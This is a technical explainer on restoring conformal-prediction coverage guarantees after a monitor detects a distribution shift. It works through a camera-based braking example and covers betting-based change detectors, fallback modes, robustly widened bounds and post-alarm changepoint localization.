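# Re-establishing calibration-based guarantees after a detected distribution change

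## What does a calibration-based guarantee promise, and what does an alarm take away?

A calibration-based guarantee is a claim about how often a predictive model's errors will stay within some bound. Engineers obtain it by comparing the model's predictions with known true answers on examples that were not used in training. The best-known method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. Its guarantee holds for any number of examples and needs no assumptions about how the model works, but it does require future data to resemble the calibration data. A deployed system can therefore run a monitor, a statistical test that raises an alarm when incoming data no longer resemble the calibration data. After an alarm, the model still runs, but the bound may no longer hold, and the operator has to establish a new guarantee using whatever data are available from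 the changed conditions.

Suppose a vehicle uses a neural network to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images. A braking controller acts on the estimate and has to allow for its error. Before deployment, the engineers compared 1,000 estimates with distances measured by another instrument, and used the errors to set a bound that the error should exceed at most one time in ten.

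Researchers have built systems close to this one. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) includes a simulated emergency-braking system that works from a network's camera-based distance estimate. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) describes a cruise control that uses conformal bounds to keep a safe following distance. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) give the general method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They write the network's output as the true quantity plus an error, bound the error statistically, and then verify the controller against every error within the bound, so the verification doesn't need a model of camera images.

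### From 1,000 errors to one threshold

The version of the method that matters here is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration examples separate from the training examples. For each calibration example the engineers compute a nonconformity score, a number that is large when the prediction fits the true answer badly. For the vehicle it is the absolute error: the gap in metres between estimated and true distance. They sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take as the threshold the score at rank

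k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the tolerated miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1 the product is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest error. Suppose (the figure is invented) that this error is 0.8 metres. When the camera's estimate is 10 metres, the controller then plans for an obstacle as near as 9.2.

The proof that the next error stays below 0.8 metres at least nine times in ten uses no facts about cameras. It assumes that the 1,000 old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If all 1,001 scores are sorted and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to land in each position. It exceeds the threshold exactly when it lands in one of the 100 positions from 902 to 1,001, so the probability of a miss is 100/1,001, just under 0.1. For general n the probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n +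 1), and the formula for k gives the smallest rank that keeps it at or below α. Ties can only lower the miss rate. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) also gives an upper bound on coverage, the probability that a new score stays within the threshold. Without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the threshold is not wastefully wide.

Unlike independent draws from one distribution, consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because an image taken a tenth of a second after another will have nearly the same error. Geng and colleagues warn that the simple method does not apply directly to such a series. The 1,000 measurements therefore have to come from separate occasions, and the 90% then refers to one new occasion, not to every moment of a drive. A common workaround for a drive of T time steps is to require a miss rate of at most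 α/T at each step, so that the risks add up to at most α. With 1,000 calibration drives and α = 0.1, the required rank exceeds 1,000 and the threshold becomes infinite once T passes 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten estimates a second.

### The average vehicle and this vehicle

The probability in that proof is an average over both the new measurement and the draw of the calibration set, so the result is called a marginal guarantee. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 identical vehicles and calibrates each with its own 1,000 measurements, the marginal guarantee limits the miss rate averaged over the fleet. But each vehicle has one threshold, and if its calibration measurements happened to have unusually small errors, that threshold is too low for every journey.

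When the scores are independent and continuous, the coverage of a threshold, given the calibration set that produced it, exactly follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) derives this by replacing each score with its percentile in the true score distribution. These percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold's coverage is its own percentile, so it is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

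For the vehicle, this distribution is Beta(901, 100), with mean 0.9001 and standard deviation 0.0095. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 0.88 to 0.92, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also gives as typical for 1,000 calibration points. In the imagined fleet, nearly half the vehicles have true coverage below 90%, and about 20 of the 1,000 are below 88%.

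*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that this is a defect, and questions the clinical relevance of a guarantee that permits poor coverage after an "unlucky" draw. The same objection applies to braking, since good coverage in the rest of the fleet does not protect the passengers of one badly calibrated car. With 1,000 measurements, though, the shortfall in question is only a percentage point or two. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compares calibration sets of 1,000 and 100 and finds the marginal figure representative enough at the larger size. At 100 measurements, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.03, and between 5 and 6% of vehicles would have coverage below 85%. An operator has only a small calibration set shortly after a change, so the distinction between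 average coverage and a single vehicle's coverage will matter more then than it does at the start.

The remedy is a calibration-conditional guarantee, under which the threshold obtained has coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The engineers raise the rank until the Beta law puts no more than δ of its probability below 1 − α. For 1,000 measurements, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means taking the 916th smallest error instead of the 901st, which gives a slightly larger threshold and average coverage of 91.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this guarantee needs independent draws from a single distribution, whereas exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee.

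### Two ways for the data to change

The distribution of the vehicle's data has two factors: how often each kind of image occurs, and how distance relates to a given image. Covariate shift is a change in how often each kind of input occurs, while the relation between input and answer stays the same. Concept shift is a change in that relation.

Covariate shift would occur if the vehicle moved to a night route. Suppose the error exceeds 0.8 metres on 5% of daylight images and 30% of dark ones, and a fifth of the calibration images were dark. The overall miss rate during calibration was 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, as intended. On a route where four fifths of the images are dark, it is 25%, although the network is no worse on any given image than before.

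Tibshirani and colleagues measured such a loss on 1,503 noise measurements from aerofoils. They fitted a linear model, set thresholds for 90% coverage, and resampled the test points to change the distribution of two of the five inputs. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test data and 82.2% on the shifted data.

The symmetry step in the proof fails. The new score is no longer equally likely to land in each of the 1,001 positions, because it now comes more often from a dark image, and dark images tend to give large errors. The old night-time errors are still a fair sample of night-time errors, and the same is true of the daytime errors. Only the proportions of the two are wrong, so weights based on the likelihood ratio (how much more or less probable an input has become) can sometimes repair the threshold.

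An example of concept shift is a knock that tilts the camera by three degrees. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) reports nearly this experiment, but with a geometric method instead of a neural network. With a plate fixed at 10 metres and a level camera, the error was 0.23 metres. A three-degree tilt raised it to 0.98 metres, and correcting for the known tilt reduced it to 0.19. The tilt alone therefore moves the error from well below a threshold of 0.8 metres to above it.

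Here too the symmetry step fails, but more goes with it. The same image now corresponds to a different distance, so the old errors no longer describe the error on any kind of image, and in general no change of proportions will make them do so. (A real tilt also alters which images arrive, since the horizon moves in the frame. Pure cases are probably rarer than the definitions suggest.)

### Betting against the old assumption

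A monitor usually tracks the evidence against exchangeability with an evidence process. After each new measurement, it computes the rank of the measurement's score among all scores so far, as a fraction p between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, and ties are broken at random, these fractions are independent and uniform. The evidence process is the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets against this. In *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021), each bet multiplies the capital by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is 1 for a bet on high ranks, −1 for a bet on low ranks and 0 for no bet. Under exchangeability the multiplier averages exactly 1, so no strategy can expect a profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, so an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being raised falsely. This bound is anytime-valid,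 meaning that it still holds if the engineers check after every measurement and stop whenever they like. If scores after a change kept ranking at the 95th percentile, each bet on high ranks would multiply the capital by 1.45, and 13 measurements would take it from 1 to more than 100.

One of two commonly used promises bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Its drawback is that the gambler's capital shrinks before the distribution changes and must be won back before the alarm can sound. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the standard procedure can have a detection delay proportional to the time that passed before the change. Their procedure starts a new bet at every time step and combines the results, which reduces the delay to the order of the logarithm of that time. In one of their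 simulations, the median delay fell by a factor of about 350 when the change came latest.

The other promise is that false alarms will be rare on average. A detector with an average run length of 10,000 goes, on average, at least 10,000 measurements before a false alarm. Ramdas (2026) notes in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that this allows a false alarm to be certain eventually and doesn't limit how early alarms come. For example, a detector meets the target if it alarms at the first measurement half the time and otherwise waits for the 20,000th. Detectors built from what Ramdas calls e-detectors rule this out, because their probability of a false alarm within the first t measurements is at most t divided by the average run length. For an average run length of 10,000, the probability is at most 1% in the first 100 measurements.

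No detector can have both a false-alarm probability below one and a finite average run length. If there is some chance that it never alarms on unchanged data, the average wait for a false alarm is infinite. For a vehicle that will run for years, a guarantee on the average rate of false alarms is probably more natural, provided that a false alarm only puts the vehicle in a cautious mode for some time.

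### What an alarm does and does not establish

An alarm is evidence against the old assumption, and the chance of a false alarm has a known limit. If all 1,000 vehicles in the fleet run a monitor with an alarm level of 100 and nothing ever changes, the expected number of false alarms is at most ten. The probability that a given alarm is genuine also depends on how common real changes are, so it need not be 99%.

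An alarm also doesn't show that coverage fell. If the vehicle moves to a sunnier route, where only one image in twenty is dark, the miss rate drops from 10% to about 6%. A monitor that bets on both high and low ranks can detect this improvement and correctly raise an alarm, because the data are no longer exchangeable. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a model for predicting sepsis is used on a younger group of patients, who are well represented in its training data and easier to predict. A standard monitor may still signal a need for intervention.

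*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for testing the model's expected loss directly, so that the alarm sounds only when that loss has risen significantly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) has the same aim. An alarm from such a monitor is evidence of harm, but it does not provide a new bound on the miss rate.

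An alarm also doesn't show when the change happened. Vovk and colleagues trained and calibrated models on white wines, switched the data to red wines at a known point, and counted how many red wines passed before the alarm. For a small neural network, the median delay was 55 wines when the score was the signed error and 88 when it was the absolute error, the score used in the vehicle example. For support vector regression, another type of model, the absolute error gave a median delay of 720, and in at least a quarter of the runs no alarm came within the 1,000 red wines available. The shortest median delay, 29 wines, came from a score that ignored the true answers and measured only how far each wine was from the nearest training example. That score would react in the same way to a shift that left the predictions as good as before, so the speed of an alarm is a poor guide to harm. In every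 run, the guarantee had already lost its basis for the red wines that arrived before any alarm, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the guarantee holds.

Finally, an alarm does not identify the new distribution, because exchangeability can fail in endlessly many ways and rejecting it does not show which one occurred. The winning bets may hint that errors have become larger, for instance, but a night route and a tilted camera can both have that effect. Prinster and colleagues run a second monitor on the inputs alone to help distinguish covariate shift from concept shift, but this does not provide the new distribution of errors. After the alarm, the vehicle's threshold of 0.8 metres may have a miss rate of 6% or 25%, and the 1,000 old measurements alone cannot determine which.

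## What should the system do between the alarm and a new guarantee?

The next image arrives a tenth of a second after the alarm, and the braking controller needs a distance for it. The suspension is the period between the old guarantee and a new one, and the fallback is the mode the system runs in during that period. The length of the suspension depends mostly on how fast labelled data arrive.

A fallback's safety must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. This requirement is easy to violate by accident, because a fallback often shares a sensor, threshold or switching rule with the component it replaces.

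### Stopping and handing over

A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop where it is, but a car on a motorway needs a safe place to stop, a way to get there and a way to measure distances as it goes. If a person is to take over instead, they must be awake, attentive and quick enough.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, gives an idea of the times involved. It covers cars that keep their own lane while a driver sits ready to take over. When such a car is about to leave its approved operating conditions, it must signal the driver to take over and continue driving itself in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the signal, and brakes to a stop at no more than about 4 m/s². At 30 metres per second, the car covers 300 metres in those ten seconds and another 112 while braking. The camera delivers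 175 estimates in that time, so even this fallback needs a working source of distance estimates.

For vehicles without a driver, EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a manoeuvre that ends in a safe stop. The vehicle may leave that state only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. Both rules describe approved conditions mainly by factors such as road type and weather. A tilted camera on a sunny motorway violates none of these conditions, so it would probably have to count as a system failure.

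A fallback meant to stop the system safely can also do harm. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. According to Cruise's recall report the following month, the software chose this fallback because it had wrongly perceived the collision as a side impact.

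Many vehicles may also need to fall back at the same time. A handful of remote operators could deal with the few false alarms expected in the fleet of 1,000, but the first snow would set off genuine alarms in most of the fleet on the same morning. Something similar happened to Waymo in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo later said that its cars treat dead lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog. Some cars stood still in already crowded streets, and the company temporarily suspended its service. An operator should therefore plan for the whole fleet needing the fallback at once, since vehicles with the same software and the same weather do not fail independently.

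### Switching to a simpler controller

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex arrangement, in which a complex controller runs the system in normal operation and a simple one serves as backup. Engineers have proved that the simple controller keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in a known set. At every step, a switch checks whether the complex controller is about to take the system out of that set and, if so, hands control to the simple one.

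For the vehicle, the simple controller might brake at 6 m/s² whenever a distance measured by radar comes close to the stopping distance, which is about 19 metres at 15 m/s. The switch depends on the vehicle's position and speed, not on the distribution of its data, so it need not wait for a statistical alarm, which typically took dozens of new examples in the wine experiments.

The main weakness of a Simplex arrangement is its reliance on the measured state. If the switch uses the distance estimated by the suspended camera network, both the switch and the simple controller act on the network's error, and the safety proof, which assumes a correct distance, no longer applies. For this vehicle, the arrangement needs a separate sensor, or at least a separately justified bound on the camera's error.

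Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use a similar idea with a single controller. The controller starts with a large safety margin and moves to smaller ones as data certify them. They assume, rather than derive, that the large margin is safe, meaning that it covers the model's error and that at least one permitted control action always exists under it. The second condition fails if, for example, the fallback margin is 12 metres and the camera estimates that an obstacle is 10 metres away. The controller then has to plan as if it had already hit the obstacle, and no braking command can satisfy that.

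### Declining to predict

A model can also withhold its answer on inputs it handles badly. On the night route, the network could withhold its estimate for dark images. The old bound would still be safe for the daylight images, but these are only a fifth of the total, so another fallback would have to do most of the driving. After the knock that tilts the camera, the network isn't known to handle any class of images well, so it would have to withhold every estimate.

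Declining works better where a person was going to make the decision anyway. For example, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that in April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used Epic Systems model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed who the patients were, and the model was raising spurious alerts. Across 24 American hospitals, the same model's daily alerts rose by 43% around the start of the pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35% (Wong et al., 2021).

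The fallback in Michigan was ordinary care without the alerts. Its safety did not depend on the model, because clinicians had looked for sepsis long before the model existed. A hospital that had reduced its own checks after installing the model would have had a less safe fallback.

### Continuing with a wider bound

The remaining option is to keep using the camera network and make the controller allow for larger errors. This can provide a guarantee if someone can put an upper bound on how far the distribution has moved.

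A common measure of that movement is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between the old and new distributions is at most ρ, the probability of any event, including the event that the error stays within the threshold, can fall by at most ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) gives the proof for a different application, deciding when an optimisation program may stop early. The proof holds the calibration set fixed, which also fixes the threshold, and subtracts ρ from the threshold's coverage. Averaging over calibration sets then gives coverage of at least 1 − α − ρ.

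To keep 90% coverage when ρ = 0.05, the engineers calibrate at 95%. With 1,000 measurements, they take the 951st smallest error instead of the 901st. For a calibration-conditional guarantee with 95% confidence, they take the 962nd. This requires no new measurements, so they can apply the wider bound immediately after the alarm.

The method works only for small shifts. As ρ approaches the tolerated miss rate of 0.1, the required calibration level approaches 100%, because a shift of size 0.1 could move a tenth of all cases to arbitrarily large errors. With 1,000 measurements, the threshold becomes infinite once ρ passes 0.099. The night route is beyond this limit. Its miss rate rises from 10% to 25%, so the total variation distance is at least 0.15, and no finite bound can be valid for every distribution that far away.

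Other measures of distance permit larger changes. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, which average some function f of the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions. Let β be the probability under the old distribution that a score stays within the threshold. The lowest value that this probability can take after the shift is

g(β) = the smallest z with β·f(z/β) + (1 − β)·f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

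The formula compares only two outcomes, within the threshold and beyond it. That is enough because grouping outcomes never increases an f-divergence (the data processing inequality). For the same reason, a limit on the shift in images and distances also limits the shift in scores. The engineers calibrate at the β for which g(β) = 0.9. For total variation, g(β) is β − ρ, as before. For the chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², it is β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)).

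On the night route, dark images have become four times as common and daylight images a quarter as common. If nothing else has changed, the chi-squared divergence is ½(0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.75²) = 1.125. The required level is then about 99.6%, so the threshold is the 997th smallest of the 1,000 errors. Chi-squared divergence does give a finite bound, because it penalises large likelihood ratios heavily and so limits how much more common the rare large errors can become. However, the threshold depends on the few worst measurements in the set and would probably make the vehicle very slow.

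A change like the camera tilt needs a different description because it may alter every error by a moderate amount. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a distance that accounts for both how far each score may move and what share of the scores may change arbitrarily. In the licence-plate experiment, a three-degree tilt added 0.75 metres to the error at a distance of 10 metres. If the engineers could show that no error grows by more than that, they could add 0.75 metres to the old threshold and keep 90% coverage with a bound of 1.55 metres. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also finds a benefit from a specialised correction on the driving dataset nuScenes. For a shift that only moves values, this correction gave 31.1 metres, compared with 36.7 metres for one that also allowed for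 arbitrary changes.

### Wider bounds for requirements over time

A controller often has to satisfy a requirement throughout a stretch of driving, such as "stay at least two metres from any obstacle for the next five seconds". Engineers can write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language that gives each trajectory a robustness value. The value is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement, and larger if it does so by a wider margin.

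Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues applied the f-divergence method to this value in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023). Their score is the robustness of the predicted trajectory minus that of the true one. They calibrate a threshold for the score, raise it to allow for the assumed shift, and subtract it from the robustness predicted at runtime. If the result is positive, the system will satisfy the requirement with at least the chosen probability. Because the score covers the whole trajectory, engineers don't have to divide the miss rate among time steps.

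In one test, a simulated F-16 had to stay above 60 feet, and the researchers increased the random noise on its height after calibration. They used 2,000 calibration trajectories, aimed for 80% coverage and allowed for a total variation distance of 0.142. Over 50 repetitions, the widened bound achieved the target and the ordinary one did not. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to groups of drones and to requirements on how they are arranged in space.

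Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to reduce the widening needed. They train a generative model to produce errors typical of a given condition, such as a level of traffic density, and calibrate on synthetic errors for the condition the vehicle currently observes. The widening then only has to cover the gap between the synthetic and real errors.

### Where would ρ come from?

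All of this assumes that the size of the shift is known, but after an unexpected change nobody knows it. The alarm is evidence that the distance is greater than zero, but it doesn't set an upper limit. Rahaman and colleagues accept that the size is impossible to know without prior knowledge, and *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* adds that coverage is very sensitive to the radius chosen for a chi-squared ball. With total variation, a wrong guess has a limited effect on coverage. If the engineers allow for a distance of 0.05 and the true distance is 0.08, coverage is still at least 87%.

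One option is for engineers to increase ρ until the system seems robust enough. Zhao and colleagues call their radius a tuning parameter and note that robust control has long worked this way. This may be good engineering, but it provides a safety factor, not a 90% guarantee.

Cauchois and colleagues estimate ρ in advance from variation within the old data. They search for input regions where scores are unusually high and choose ρ large enough to preserve coverage in every region above a minimum size. They describe the procedure as well motivated but heuristic. It would probably help with the night route, since a fifth of the calibration images were dark, but not with the tilt, because none of the old images look like they came from a tilted camera.

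An operator can also estimate ρ after the change. Rahaman and colleagues suggest using a few new trajectories, or data from similar known conditions if no new ones are available. But measuring a distance between distributions also takes data. Zhao and colleagues used 800 trajectories from each distribution in their robot-arm study, which they say was to validate the method. An operator with 800 labelled examples from the new distribution could calibrate on those and would not need ρ.

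*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) reduces the guesswork by estimating the change in the inputs from unlabelled data. It keeps an assumed radius only for the change in the relation between input and answer, which cannot be estimated without labels. This leaves little to guess under a pure covariate shift, but nearly everything when a camera is tilted.

Perhaps the most practical approach is to start with a threshold the system can use and calculate how large a distribution change it can tolerate. Cauchois and colleagues show that every threshold has such a radius. Suppose that, at walking pace, the braking controller can cope with a threshold set at the 980th smallest error. That threshold has an average coverage of 97.9% on the old data, so it keeps at least 90% coverage for any total variation distance up to 0.079. The engineers can work this out before deployment. Someone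 still has to judge whether a particular change is smaller than 0.079, and the change on the night route clearly isn't.

### What a cautious vehicle does not meet

A fallback makes it harder to establish a new guarantee. A parked vehicle collects no relevant measurements. A vehicle that drives slowly on quiet roads and leaves large gaps collects many, but few show a car braking hard ten metres ahead at 50 km/h. Its data differ from the old calibration set because both the world and its own behaviour have changed. A bound calibrated on such data covers cautious driving, and the operator would need a further argument to extend it to normal driving.

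A partial remedy is to run the suspended network in the background, which engineers often call shadow mode. The network receives every image and the vehicle records its estimates, but the controller does not use them. A radar or another instrument measures the true distances. Comparing these with the estimates gives new error measurements without any risk from the network itself.

These recorded errors are a reasonable basis for a new threshold if a person has taken over and drives the usual routes in the usual way, because the images will be close to those of normal operation, but not if the vehicle is crawling. The second instrument also has to work in the changed conditions, and it may not in heavy snow.

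Background recording cannot capture what happens when the controller acts on the estimates. An overestimate leads to late braking, which brings the vehicle closer to the obstacle and produces an image that a careful human driver would rarely have produced. Trakas and colleagues describe the same feedback loop in their setting: the margin influences the control action, which influences the error that the margin is supposed to cover. So the recorded errors can calibrate the estimator on the situations it was shown, but they can't establish how safely the estimator and controller would drive together.

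Silencing a hospital's sepsis model also makes its predictions easier to check. When the model is active, an alert may lead to treatment that prevents the illness, and the correct alert then looks false in the record. A silent model avoids this because it doesn't influence treatment. When the hospital switches the alerts back on, clinicians will respond to them again, and a form of the problem will return.

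### Which studies test the fallback?

Much recent work on runtime monitoring evaluates the alarm but not the response to it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to warn a test pilot 0.25 seconds before an aircraft exceeds a safety limit. In simulation, the share of late or missing warnings stayed within the guaranteed rate. The study did not test whether a pilot could abort the manoeuvre in time, and a person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a simple signal.

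*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) looks for warnings of failure in the internal activity of a robot-control model. Covering part of the camera image reduced the model's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts, and the best detector ranked the moments before a failure well above other moments. However, it also raised 3.32 warnings per attempt when nothing covered the image, so a fallback triggered by those warnings would have repeatedly interrupted the robot's work. Mahato and Ren state that they tested no supervisor, fallback policy or safety guarantee, although an appendix records some exploratory responses, such as aborting the task.

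Some studies include the system's response. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative worst-case robustness value triggers a safety override. Trakas and colleagues include the fallback margin in the control loop from the first step of their simulated robot navigation, but they only assume that the margin is safe.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the wider bound most directly, by simulating a vehicle on a two-lane road with two other moving agents in ten environments that differed increasingly from the calibration data. When the vehicle planned its route only once, at the start, the old bound led to frequent safety violations. Repeated replanning prevented many of the collisions, even where coverage had dropped. With the widened bounds, coverage stayed at the 90% target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten environments. But these bounds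 were in force from the start of each run, so the experiment did not include the delay before an alarm or the switch to the fallback.

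## Which observations belong to the new distribution?

A new threshold has to be calculated from errors recorded after the change, but the alarm doesn't show when the change happened. In the wine experiments, the median delay between the change and the alarm ranged from 29 to 720 wines. If the vehicle's monitor raises the alarm 88 measurements after the change, the last 200 measurements before the alarm include 112 from the old distribution, and the engineers don't know which ones.

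### What old scores do to a new threshold

Suppose a share ε of the calibration scores is old, and the engineers set the threshold so that a share α of the mixture exceeds it. New scores make up 1 − ε of the mixture. If a new score exceeds the threshold with probability m, new scores contribute (1 − ε)m to the mixture's miss rate, and this cannot be more than α. So m is at most α/(1 − ε). It reaches that value when every old score lies below the threshold, and coverage on new data is then

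1 − α/(1 − ε) = (1 − α − ε)/(1 − ε).

With α = 0.1, coverage falls to 0.857 when 30% of the scores are old and to 0.80 when half are. For the window with 112 old measurements out of 200, it is 0.77. If the 88 new scores were added to the original 1,000, 92% of the scores would be old, the threshold could lie entirely among the old errors, and coverage could be zero. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound of the same form for contaminated calibration data.

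The tilted camera probably comes close to this worst case, because most old errors are smaller than the new ones. The night route is milder. If half the window comes from the old route, half the images in the window are dark, compared with four fifths on the new route. If 10% of the window exceeds the threshold, at most 20% of the dark images do, so the miss rate on the new route is at most 16%, rather than the worst case of 20%.

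Leftover old scores can also make the bound too wide, which is the safer error. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, show that if the contaminating scores tend to be larger than the clean ones, coverage stays at or above its target for any amount of contamination, and the only drawback is a wider bound. In their regression simulations, coverage went from too high to too low roughly where the contaminating noise became smaller than the clean noise. A vehicle that moves to a sunnier route would therefore brake too early for a while. When conditions get worse, which is the more urgent case, leftover old scores make the threshold too low.

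### Why no method can always cover the changepoint

The obvious remedy is to estimate when the change happened and drop all earlier observations. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, show how to attach a confidence level to this estimate, using a method that works with any detector. After the alarm, the method returns a set of candidate times that ideally contains the changepoint with, say, 90% probability.

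That promise can't hold for every possible changepoint t if a false alarm is certain eventually. The set contains only times up to the alarm, so it can include t with probability at least 90% only if the alarm comes at t or later with at least that probability. Whether an alarm comes before t depends only on the data before t, which have the same distribution whether or not a change follows. So on data that never change, the detector would also have at least a 90% chance of reaching t without an alarm. Since this would be true for every t, the detector would have at least a 90% chance of never raising an alarm. But a detector with a finite average run length eventually raises a false alarm with probability 1.

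The problem is large in practice. CUSUM, a classical detector, tracks the evidence of a change since whichever starting time makes that evidence strongest. Its waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential. If that wait averages 10,000 measurements and the change comes at measurement 50,000, the chance of reaching the change without a false alarm is about e⁻⁵, or less than 1%.

Saha and Ramdas therefore aim for a conditional guarantee that, if the alarm came at or after the changepoint, the set contains the changepoint with probability at least 90%. The guarantee doesn't help determine whether the alarm is genuine. After a false alarm, the method may still return plausible-looking dates, all of them wrong. If the detector limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the guarantee can be made unconditional. With a limit of 1%, the set contains the changepoint with probability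 at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%.

### Testing every candidate time

The method tests each time t up to the alarm as a possible changepoint and keeps those it cannot reject. If the change happened at t, measurements before t come from the old distribution and those from t onwards come from the new one. In the simplest case, the engineers know the density before the change, f₀, and the density after it, f₁. They multiply the ratios f₁/f₀ of successive measurements, going backwards from t − 1. A large product means that some measurements before t already look new, so the change probably came earlier. They also multiply the ratios f₀/f₁ going forwards from t, where a large product means that the change probably came later.

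The method keeps t if neither product ever reaches 2/(γr), where γ is the tolerated error of the set (0.1 for a 90% set) and r is the probability that the detector, run on unchanged data, raises no alarm before t. If t is the true changepoint, each product is the capital of a gambler making fair bets. By Ville's inequality, each reaches the limit with probability at most γr/2, so the method wrongly rejects t with probability at most γr. The limit includes r because only a fraction r of runs reach t without a false alarm. Dividing γr by r gives an error probability of at most γ among those runs.

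This version requires the engineers to know the old distribution exactly, or at least to know a family of distributions with one member that represents the worst case for false alarms. They also have to rerun the detector on simulated old data to estimate r. The new distribution can be largely unknown, provided it belongs to a class that does not overlap with the old one. For the vehicle, 1,000 calibration errors give a good estimate of the old distribution but don't determine it exactly.

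In one set of simulations, the data were normal with standard deviation 1, and their mean rose from 0 to 1 at measurement 100. The alarm came 12.8 measurements later on average. With a target coverage of 90%, the set contained the changepoint in 94.8% of the runs with a genuine alarm, and it held 12.4 candidates on average. This size is about as expected, because the limit is close to 20 and each measurement multiplies the evidence by e^0.5 on average, so rejecting a candidate takes about six measurements on either side. A variant that uses simulation to find tighter limits had 90.6% coverage and 9.7 candidates on average. When the method was given only an upper bound of 0.25 on the old mean and a lower bound of 0.75 on the new one, the sets grew to about 24 candidates.

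Saha and Ramdas also tried smaller changes, with a detector that raised false alarms more often:

| Change in mean | Changepoint | Coverage after genuine alarms | Coverage over all runs | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 100 | 91.6% | 86.4% | 34.6 |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 100 | 89.6% | 82.8% | 23.8 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 500 | 90.2% | 54.6% | 34.4 |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 500 | 90.6% | 51.2% | 23.2 |

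With the later changepoint, about four in ten runs ended in a false alarm before the change occurred. The conditional guarantee held up well, but an operator who treated it as unconditional would have been wrong nearly half the time.

### Dating the change without knowing the old distribution

*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a later method that doesn't require knowing the old distribution. It assumes only that the data are exchangeable before the change and exchangeable after it. The method replaces the likelihood ratios with bets on ranks, as in the monitor described earlier. It goes forwards from t and backwards from t − 1, ranking each score among those visited so far in that direction. If t is the changepoint, betting on either sequence of ranks is unlikely to win much. If the detector is also based on ranks,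 it behaves the same way on any unchanged distribution, so the engineers can easily find the probability r by simulating the detector with uniform random numbers.

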